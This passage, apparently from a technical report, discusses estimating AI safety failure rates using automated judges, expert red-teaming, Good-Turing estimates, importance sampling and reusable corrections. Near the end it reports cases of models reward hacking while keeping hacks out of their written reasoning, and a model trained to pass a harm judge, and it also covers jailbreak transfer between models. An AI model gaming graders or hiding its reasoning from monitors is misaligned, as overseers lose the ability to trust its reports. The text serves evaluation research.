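Each of the 40 scenarios now has one result from the program and one from the experts, so the correction for automated judges also applies here. Experts broke 77% of the scenarios that the program broke and 30% of those it didn't. Applying these rates to all 400 scenarios gives an estimate that an expert could break 44% of them in ten hours.

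The eight scenarios that only the expert broke count towards this estimate, even if the program would never have written the prompts that broke them. They count because the laboratory samples scenarios at random and leaves the expert free to choose the prompts. The laboratory samples only from the list of scenarios, so the estimate does not cover a harmful goal that nobody put on the list.

The program saves only a little expert time. Adding its results lowers the standard error from 7.9 points to 7.1, about as much as nine more expert campaigns would. The 40 actual campaigns take 400 expert hours, and the 95% interval still runs from about 30% to 58%. A program whose successes matched the experts' more closely would help more.

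Experts differ in skill, and they learn as they work. If one person runs all 40 campaigns, a trick that works on the third scenario may also work on twenty later ones, and the result depends as much on that person as on the model. The laboratory should assign the scenarios at random to many experts and include the differences between experts in its margin of error. It also has to keep effort the same across scenarios. Nasr and colleagues urge caution about their own comparison partly because participants spent very different amounts of effort on different scenarios.

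Repeated campaigns could track changes over time. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan's competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, which keeps the test relevant but makes the rounds hard to compare. A lower attack success rate could mean safer models, harder scenarios or less skilled participants. Including one old model in every round would help separate these explanations, although returning participants would already know some of its weaknesses.

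### Adding human finds to the automated suite

When an expert finds a new kind of failure, the laboratory can add the prompt that caused it to the automated tests and check every later version of the model for the same failure. It can also have a program write hundreds of variations on the prompt. Mulla and colleagues recommend this division of labour, in which people find an approach and programs explore variations on it. The variations give the laboratory a small area of the unfamiliar region, rather than a single point, to sample, label and correct in the usual way.

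An attack that succeeded once may not make a reliable test, because models don't always respond the same way to the same input. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that many failed on the same model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, one replay has a 50% chance of missing the weakness, and five replays have about a 3% chance.

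How well an attack carries over to other models also depends on which model it originally broke. The 44 rerun attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack on one model to another, which may exaggerate how well attacks carry over, but that wouldn't explain why they carried over so much better in one direction than in the other.

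A laboratory could therefore make its model look safer by adding attacks that worked only on other models. Gray Swan published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that had worked on none of the closed models. Adding them to the test suite for one of those closed models would probably lower its average failure rate without making the model safer. Adding only attacks that had already worked on that model would raise the rate. An expanded suite is useful for checking whether old weaknesses have returned, but its average means little unless the laboratory knows how often each kind of attack occurs in use.

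The suite also expands only to cover kinds of input that people have already tried. An engineer's trust-region search moves into new regions too, but it checks every new design with a high-fidelity run, whereas a test suite can run for months without anyone trying inputs outside it.

### Estimating the kinds of failure that nobody has seen

The Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how much a sample has missed. Biologists use it for undiscovered species. Suppose a laboratory reviews 1,000 randomly chosen sessions with an AI agent and finds failures in 60 of them. The failures fall into 24 kinds, 9 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure is 9 in 1,000, or 0.9%.

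If the laboratory removed one session and compared it with the other 999, its failure would look new only if no other session had the same kind of failure. This is true of 9 of the 1,000 sessions. A related formula, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also uses, estimates the total number of kinds from how many were seen once and how many were seen twice. If 5 kinds were seen twice, the estimate is 24 + 9² / (2 × 5), or about 32, so about eight remain undiscovered.

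The guarantees for the basic estimate are weak. With 1,000 sessions, a bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the true chance within about 16 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. Narrowing that to one point would take roughly 257,000 sessions.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, get tighter bounds by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind in each session is below 10%. With one possible stake, each session without a new kind multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is exactly 10%, the gambler breaks even on average, and if it is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the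 money reaches $20, the laboratory can conclude that the chance of a new kind is below 10%, and it can check after every session without weakening the guarantee. Sixty-two sessions in a row without a new kind would be enough, but each session with one undoes the gains from about twelve sessions. Li and colleagues divide the money between many stakes and starting times, because the early sessions are full of new kinds.

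On real sessions with coding agents, the method needed 3,045 labelled sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. With a cheap judge and random checks, it needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. A model supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment did not measure how well the method works with human experts.

The method allows testers to favour some inputs, as long as the laboratory knows how much more or less likely each input was to be tested than to come up in real use, and no input was too under-represented. Expert red-teaming prompts don't meet the first condition, because they aren't random draws and nobody can say how likely an expert was to think of a particular prompt. The method can therefore bound the unseen failures that ordinary users would run into, but not those that a determined attacker might find. It also counts trivial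 and catastrophic failures equally.

The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a kind. When *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* grouped its items very finely, almost every item was its own kind and the estimated chance of something new stayed near 100%. Coarse groups can push the estimate toward zero. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 strategies drawn up from those same attempts, and thousands of attempts used each of the most successful strategies. Counting the strategies that occurred only once would suggest that almost nothing remained to discover, but this would be partly because participants reused what worked and partly because the list had no category for anything else.

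Counting people instead of prompts avoids some of these problems. Suppose a laboratory picks twelve experts at random from a large pool and gives each the same ten-hour testing task, without letting them share notes. Together they find 20 kinds of failure, 9 of which only one expert found. Leaving out one expert at random would lose 9/12, or 0.75, kinds on average, so a thirteenth expert would probably add slightly less than one new kind. The laboratory doesn't need to know how likely any prompt was, because it chose the experts at random. The estimate applies only to ten hours' work by people from that pool, and an attacker may have different skills and far more time.

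## Can a few expert hours say anything about rare failures?

Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to measure because they are rare. A laboratory may worry that its AI agent will delete a customer's files, but its experts may find no example in the transcripts they read. If the agent handles a billion requests, a failure rate of one in a million still means about 1,000 incidents.

### What a clean test shows

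Suppose experts read 200 randomly chosen transcripts and find no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass this test 13% of the time, so the experts can't rule out a rate of 1%. A model that fails 1.5% of the time would pass about 5% of the time, which makes 1.5% the 95% upper bound. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3 / number of clean trials

The 3 comes from solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the experts find one failure among the 200, the upper bound rises to about 2.4%.

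The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as experts review more transcripts. An expert who reviews ten transcripts an hour needs 20 hours for 200. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 transcripts with no failures, or 3,000 hours.

Clean tests are also poor at comparing models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to avoid a coding mistake that can leak a password. In 2,000 attempts, typically neither the original nor the retrained model made the mistake. Confirming that the training had made the mistake rarer took a few hundred thousand attempts, which was feasible only because a program marked the answers.

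### False alarms at low rates

An automated judge can read far more transcripts than experts can, but its false alarms can outnumber its correct flags even when 2% of replies are unsafe, as in the earlier example. Now suppose only one transcript in 1,000 is unsafe, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. On 100,000 transcripts it gives:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
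|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

About 11 of every 12 flags are false, and the judge's failure rate of 1.09% is 11 times the true rate.

The earlier corrections don't help much here. If the specificity is 98.9% but the laboratory assumes 99%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a failure rate of 0.21% instead of 0.1%. Measuring specificity with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 expert labels on safe transcripts. The tuned weight is safer, but ρ² is only 0.07, so the judge adds about as much precision as 8% more expert labels would.

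The judge is much more useful for finding failures. An expert finds one failure in every 12 transcripts the judge flags, compared with one in every 1,000 transcripts read at random.

### Failures that the judge passes

Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. Experts read all 1,000 and confirm 80 failures. They also read a random 300 of the other 99,000 and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 1% of those 99,000 transcripts, or about 990, could still be failures. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 1.07%, and the judge may have caught only 7% of the failures.

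If the experts had found one failure among the 300, the estimate for the full set would have been 330 failures, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 1,800. The experts would have to read about 3,700 of the passed transcripts and find no failures to show that those transcripts contain no more than 80, the number already confirmed.

Sorting the passed transcripts by the judge's score can help if most of the missed failures scored just below the threshold. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports simulations in which this kind of sampling efficiently estimated the share of violations that a moderation system catches. But this sampling can weaken the guarantee. If 200 of the 300 expert labels go to the 4,000 highest-scoring passed transcripts, only 100 are left for the other 95,000. Even if the experts found no failures, there could still be about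 2,850 missed failures instead of 990.

A second judge may not find the missing failures either. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied Jev, a commercial judge that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. Laboratories can send the replies that Jev is unsure about to a stronger judge and accept its confident verdicts. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to write replies that Jev rated as safe. They then took 200 replies from the last 50 training steps of two runs, choosing a set number from each of several groups, and had two people label them:

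| Group | Replies labelled | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and another judge, Qwen3Guard, both pass | 98 | 2 |
| Jev confidently passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 8 |
| Jev is unsure | 40 | 9 |

Jev had confidently flagged the other two replies. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge in this study, caught 7 of the 9 harmful replies that Jev was unsure about, but none of the 10 that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of those 10, and it was the same one.

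With only ten replies, catching none is compatible with a true catch rate of up to 26%. The two people often disagreed and never both labelled any of the ten harmful, so these may be borderline cases. Training a model to satisfy Jev also tends to leave behind the failures that Jev can't detect.

But Jev had a similar weakness on an existing set of human-labelled replies, where it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones. Llama-Guard-3, set to refer the same share of replies to a stronger judge, confidently passed 15 of those 30. If their errors were unrelated, the two judges would have had only about three in common. Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 93% to 99% cut its confident misses from 11.2% of harmful replies to 1.9%, but 63% of all replies then needed the stronger judge.

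The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the replies passed by both Jev and Qwen3Guard were harmful. That estimate depends heavily on refusals, which made up 94.5% of those replies but only 15 of the 98 that people read. Finding 15 refusals harmless would, on its own, be consistent with up to 18% of these refusals being harmful. It is reasonable to assume that the true rate is much lower, but not that it is zero. In runs with a different judge, missed harm appeared to rise, mostly because of replies that opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

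### Sampling where failures are likely

Engineers estimate how often rare failures happen with multifidelity importance sampling, which uses a fast, low-fidelity simulation to choose the conditions for the slow, high-fidelity runs. Suppose 1% of flights meet severe gusts, and a wing panel fails in 5% of those flights and no others, so the true failure rate is 0.05%. An engineer who makes 200 high-fidelity runs on randomly chosen flights has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

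The method that Peherstorfer and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Run the cheap simulation on a large random sample of flight conditions, and record the conditions where it predicts failure.
2. Fit a probability distribution, q, to those conditions.
3. Draw new conditions from q and run the expensive simulation on each.
4. Weight each failure by how likely its condition is in real flight, p, divided by how likely it is under q.

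The estimate is:

failure rate ≈ (1/m) × sum of [failure(z) × p(z) / q(z)]

Here m is the number of high-fidelity runs, and failure(z) is 1 if the high-fidelity simulation fails under condition z and 0 if it doesn't.

If half the draws from q are severe gusts, the engineer samples them 50 times as often as they occur, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 100 of the 200 runs have severe gusts and about 5 of those fail, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02 / 200 = 0.05%. Random sampling would need about 10,000 runs for the same precision. The engineer must use the high-fidelity simulation in step 3, because the low-fidelity one would only give its own failure rate.

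The estimate is unbiased if q gives some chance to every condition that can occur in flight and cause a failure. A laboratory can easily meet this requirement for transcripts that already exist. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a content-moderation system that has worked this way daily for over a year. It samples popular and risky-looking content more heavily, then reweights the results to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the rules. A language model labels the content, and the operators check its labels against a trusted set.

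### When the cheap model misses a kind of failure

Suppose the panel can also fail through flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration. Flutter conditions occur on another 1% of flights and break the panel in 20% of them, which raises the true failure rate to 0.25%. The cheap simulation does not model flutter. If q never includes flutter conditions, the estimate stays at 0.05%, a fifth of the true rate. More runs make the estimate look more certain but don't correct it.

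A tiny chance of sampling flutter helps little. If one draw in 10,000 from q is a flutter condition, a flutter failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.0001 = 100. In 99.6% of tests, the engineer sees no flutter failure and still reports about 0.05%. In the rest, a single failure pushes the estimate to about 50%. These estimates average to the right answer, but none is close to it.

The engineer can limit this problem by drawing half the conditions from real flight and half from q, so that no weight exceeds 2. But 100 random runs still have only an 18% chance of including a flutter failure. If they include no failures of any kind, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is still about 3%, by the rule of three.

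*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models. The method finds a model's rare failures by sampling from an altered, less safe version, made by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered version are harmful, and the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the normal one to write each of them. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests on small models, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about this size, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

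They also asked the normal models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully on a single attempt, and 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. An automated judge marked the replies, so false alarms may account for part of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 safe replies 63% of the time. This judge probably had a lower error rate than that, because it flagged at least one reply for only 18% of questions to another model, Olmo-3-7B.

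Experts could help by checking the flagged replies with the largest weights. In the example with 500 replies, one false alarm on an ordinary refusal with a weight of 1 would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, 20 times the true rate. But all 500 replies answer the same prompt, so 200 expert labels would cover only a few prompts. The method also requires access to the model's parameters.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered version instead. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such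 events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the normal model and repeatedly shift sampling toward unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested what happens when the altered model misses a kind of failure. In one coding task, none of the failures they had counted in the normal model appeared in the altered model's sample. Two weighted estimates were 1.3% and 1.6% of the directly counted rate, and their 95% intervals reached no higher than 2.6% of it. In another task, a single rare failure made up most of the total weight in the estimate, which was 11 times too high. The laboratory would have no warning of either error, because only the direct count shows which failures are missing.

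They prefer a different method. Safety training changes how likely a model is to write each word, and they reverse and exaggerate that change until failures are common. They then measure how quickly the failure rate changes with the exaggeration, and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. Suppose 12% of attempts fail at a strength of 4.5, and each step back of 1 divides the rate by 5. The model before safety training, at strength 0, would then fail about 9 times in 100,000, and the safety-trained model, one step further back, about 2 times in 100,000. With 1,024 marked attempts per measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the worst was about eight times too low. Programs marked all the attempts, so the results don't show how well the method works with expert verdicts.

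These methods estimate how often a given prompt leads to a failure. Searching for rare dangerous prompts is harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest failures, so the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from the worst test scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tested. They start with each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the bad behaviour in response to it. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once, but it is 100,000 times as likely to cause a failure as a prompt with a probability of 1 in a billion.

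Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst has 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1% therefore multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. If each further tenfold step does the same, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

To do this with more than two prompts, they convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

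log(share of prompts above a score) = a × score + b

The laboratory extends the line to the number of prompts it expects after release. It can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all those prompts, which may be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, mostly with requests for help with dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For the misuse tests, this share rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much less accurate.

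Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful replies. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and searched them for a key term, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains, without adapting to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had evaluated. A laboratory going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would have to extrapolate to a million times as many, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

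Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities for whole harmful replies, and found that the resulting forecasts worked well on unseen prompts. But this was an easy test. They used about 2,300 prompts to forecast the risk from about 5,400. Because the prompts were rewrites of 309 questions and were split at random, nearly every question would have appeared in both sets.

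*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports worse results with real user prompts marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest chance, across a set of prompts, that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

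They trace the errors to three causes. Random noise in the test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true relationship may also curve away from the straight line in either direction. Finally, the test set may lack a rare kind of dangerous prompt, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. Such missing prompts may explain why their forecasts did worse than the earlier ones. In the earlier misuse tests, a single model wrote all the prompts for each substance from the same instruction, so those prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

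Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model to make its worst failures more predictable. In an artificial test where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The training needs safeguards, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Without the main safeguard, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

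Experts can help with the rare kinds of prompt that a test set leaves out, but adding their prompts to the set would distort the forecast. If one real prompt in a million is of a certain kind, including one in a set of 1,000 makes that kind 1,000 times too common. The laboratory can instead estimate failures of that kind separately, using records of real use to count how often it occurs and experts to judge how often the model fails on it. If one conversation in a million is of this kind and experts find failures in 5 of 50 randomly chosen examples, the laboratory should expect about 100 such failures per billion conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 220, assuming the count is accurate. The laboratory would need to check an automated classifier before using it for the count, because even one that wrongly flagged only 1% of other conversations would produce about 10,000 false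 alarms for every real example.

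## Does a correction measured on one model hold for the next?

Every correction so far needs expert labels, so a laboratory that releases a new model every few months would have to keep paying for them. In the running example, 200 labels showed that the judge flags 80% of unsafe transcripts and passes about 95% of safe ones. The laboratory could run the same judge on 10,000 of the next model's transcripts, put the two old percentages into the Rogan-Gladen formula, and get a corrected failure rate without new expert labels. Fiedler calls this shared calibration and shows that the corrected rate can be badly wrong.

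### The condition for reuse

The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid if the failure rate changes, but not if the judge's sensitivity or specificity does. A laboratory can therefore reuse it on the next model only if the judge's error rates depend on whether a reply is truly unsafe, as Lee and colleagues assume, and not on which model wrote it.

A change in writing style could violate this condition. For example, the old model might refuse dangerous requests in one stock sentence, which almost any judge marks as safe, while the new one explains at length why each request is dangerous. A judge that reacts to alarming words will then flag more of the new model's refusals, although they are just as safe.

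PPI++ avoids the problem by using labels from the model under test. Fiedler proves that it can work with another model's labels only if its weight is 1/J, where J is Youden's J, and that this turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction. The reason is that:

flag rate = J × true rate + false-alarm rate

If the judge treats two models alike, a one-point difference in their true failure rates changes the flag rate by only J points, so the laboratory has to divide the difference in flag rates by J to recover the true difference. In the running example J is 0.75, which makes the weight 1.34, compared with a best weight of 0.43 with fresh labels. A worse judge has a smaller J, so a laboratory relying on old labels has to give its verdicts more weight, whereas with fresh labels it could give them less.

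### How a low J amplifies a mismatch

Dividing by J also magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour between the two models. Fiedler derives the resulting error, which for a failure rate is:

error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / J

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on the old model, and the new model fails 2% of the time. If specificity falls to 93% on the new model, the judge flags about 8.5% of its replies, and the old correction gives a failure rate of 4.6%, more than twice the true rate. If sensitivity falls by two points instead, the corrected rate is 1.95%, close to the true 2%. A change in specificity shifts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal change in sensitivity, because there are 49 safe replies for every unsafe one. If J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) were 0.1 instead of 0.75,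 the same two-point fall in specificity would add nearly 20 points to the estimate.

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. In one set of simulations, J was 0.3 for the first model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. The shared correction became more biased as the gap in J grew. At the largest gap, it was more biased than the judge's raw verdicts, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. In another set, J differed by only 0.05 between the models, but the intervals still missed the true difference too often, especially when J was low. PPI++ with labels from both models did much better in both sets.

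### A confident result in the wrong direction

Fiedler also compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler treated Qwen as the older model with existing labels and Gemma as the new one.

On the biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for Qwen but only 0.18 for Gemma 3. It accepted about 98% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was in fact the more accurate model, by 4.8 points, but the estimates were:

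| Method | Labelled answers | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | none | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | 239 from Qwen | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | 239 from each | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, separate | about 120 from each | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The shared correction made Qwen look nearly 22 points better than Gemma, and the whole interval was on the wrong side of zero. The judge accepted 66.7% of Gemma's answers and 78.2% of Qwen's, a difference of −11.5 points, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.53 gives −21.8. A shared correction divides both models' results by the same positive J, so it can never reverse the judge's ranking. If the judge has ranked two models wrongly, the correction makes the gap look bigger.

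With the same total number of labels, PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate was nearly three times too large. When Fiedler doubled the labels, the PPI++ interval narrowed to between 8.2 and 18.5 points and did not include the true difference.

### From accuracy tests to safety tests

These experiments measured accuracy against an answer key instead of expert judgments, so the size of the errors may not carry over to safety tests. A safety judge may be more consistent across models, because many safe replies are plain refusals. But safety failures are much rarer than wrong answers in biology, so a smaller shift is enough to ruin the estimate. Across four subjects and two judges, the share of correct answers that Fiedler's judges accepted differed between the models by 2 to 24 points. If a safety judge's specificity fell by the smallest of these amounts, a failure rate of 2% would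 appear to more than double, as in the earlier example.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also provides some direct evidence from safety judges. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy was 45% for Llama and 58% for Gemma, or a J of about −0.10 and 0.16. A negative J means the judge flagged harmless outputs more often than harmful ones, so a correction measured on Gemma would move Llama's estimate in the wrong direction. Both J values would probably be higher on ordinary transcripts, which include more plain refusals.

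### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

Shen and colleagues take a more cautious approach, assuming only that the judge's error rates lie within certain ranges. They allow the ranges to come from outside sources, which could include earlier models.

Suppose the laboratory has no labels for the new model but is confident that the judge's sensitivity is between 60% and 90% and its false-alarm rate is between 4% and 7%. If the judge flags 8% of the new transcripts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.1%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure based on an earlier model's correction, but the range is too wide to rank most pairs of models, and running the judge on more transcripts would not narrow it.

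In their experiments, though, Shen and colleagues set the ranges using human labels of the tested model's outputs, so this version of the method still needs fresh labels. They tested it on unsafe replies from Alpaca-7B, among other data, and left the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

They also find that if a laboratory fixes the judge's error rates at wrong values, the resulting bias remains however large the samples grow. When failures are rare, the bias comes mostly from the error in the false-alarm rate. In the running example, their formulas give an estimate about 2.4 points too high if the laboratory fixes the false-alarm rate two points too low, even with 200 fresh labels from the new model. The labels remove only about 6% of the error, because the 9,800 unlabelled transcripts outweigh them.

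If the automated test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate were the same on the new model as on the old one, reusing the old values would cut the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.4. But even if the sensitivity were exactly the same, reusing both old rates would be better than estimating them again only if the old false-alarm rate was within about one percentage point of the new one.

### Training against the judge

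So far the judge's errors have differed between models by accident. Developers can also cause these differences by training a model to get good scores from the judge.

Suppose a model gives 500 unsafe replies in 10,000. The judge catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe replies. Developers then train the model to avoid flags, which removes nine-tenths of the failures that the judge can detect and none of the others. The model now gives 140 unsafe replies, of which the judge catches 40. The model is much safer, but the judge's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 29%. The old correction still uses 80%, so it gives a failure rate of about 0.4% when the true rate is 1.4%. If the training also halved the share of safe replies wrongly flagged, the old correction would give a negative failure rate, and the laboratory could at least tell that something had changed.

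Something similar happened in a Google training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026, for all figures).

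The sensitivity of a monitor that catches every hack the model mentions in its reasoning, but no others, would have fallen from 89% to 64%. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the monitor would have caught 89 at the start and 80 at the end. Dividing both counts by the original sensitivity to correct them gives 100 and 90, so the laboratory would report a 10% fall in hacks.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the signs of hacking in the solutions are an indirect measure. But Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause.

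Developers may train against a measure without knowing it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

Other changes to training can have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The model still learned to hack, but its reasoning described solving the problem properly. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that its agents found more complex hacks, which were harder to detect, as training scaled up.

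### The same problem in wing design

An engineer's optimiser can exploit the errors of a cheap simulation in much the same way. Suppose 100 wings all have a true drag of 120 counts, and the low-fidelity simulation's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5 counts. The wing with the lowest simulated drag will typically show about 107 counts, because the simulation underestimates its drag the most. A correction measured on randomly chosen wings would average about zero, so it would leave that wing's error of 13 counts in place. A laboratory that picks the best of 100 versions of a model by judge score has the same problem, even if it never trained any of them against the judge.

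The high-fidelity run in each round of a trust-region search guards against this, because a single run gives the drag of the new design almost exactly. But training can change all of a model's replies at once, and a laboratory needs many expert verdicts to measure the effect. If the true failure rate fell from 5% to 2%, 200 expert labels before training and 200 after would measure the 3-point fall with a standard error of 1.8 points. The laboratory could notice that its correction had failed completely, but it could not check every training step the way engineers check each new design.

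### When to collect fresh labels

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and comparing the values before sharing a correction. A clear difference rules out sharing, but a shared correction can still be wrong when no clear difference appears. On the mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had J values of 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.6.

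When failures are rare, the check can also require more expert labels than a new estimate. In the running example, the laboratory would need expert labels on about 3,100 safe replies to show that a change in specificity had not moved the estimate by more than one point. With about 1,200 fresh labels, it could use PPI++ to estimate the new model's failure rate directly to within one point. Sharing makes more sense if the laboratory will use the same judge and models in many later tests, because one check can then cover all of them.

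A workable rule depends on what has changed since the experts last labelled a random sample:

| What has changed | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the number of transcripts | The old labels |
| The judge | The new judge's verdicts on the old labelled transcripts |
| The model or its safeguards | Fresh labels on the new system's outputs |
| The attack program or the mix of prompts | Fresh labels on the new outputs |
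| Developers trained the model against the judge, or used its scores to choose a version | Fresh labels, collected after the last training or selection step |

The case in the second row costs little to handle because the experts' verdicts on the old transcripts remain valid whichever judge reads them. In the last three rows, the laboratory should treat a reused correction as provisional and not use it to rank models or approve a release. It can still use the old error rates to plan how many new expert labels to buy and which transcripts to favour for review. If the judge has changed more than expected, the plan will waste some expert time, but the new estimate will still be valid as long as every transcript has a known chance of expert review.

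## Do expert tests themselves match behaviour in real use?

New expert labels can make an automated test agree with the experts, but they can't make it more accurate than the experts are. A laboratory can measure the experts' own error only by comparing the expert test with real use, which engineers call validation.

### Wind tunnels and flight tests

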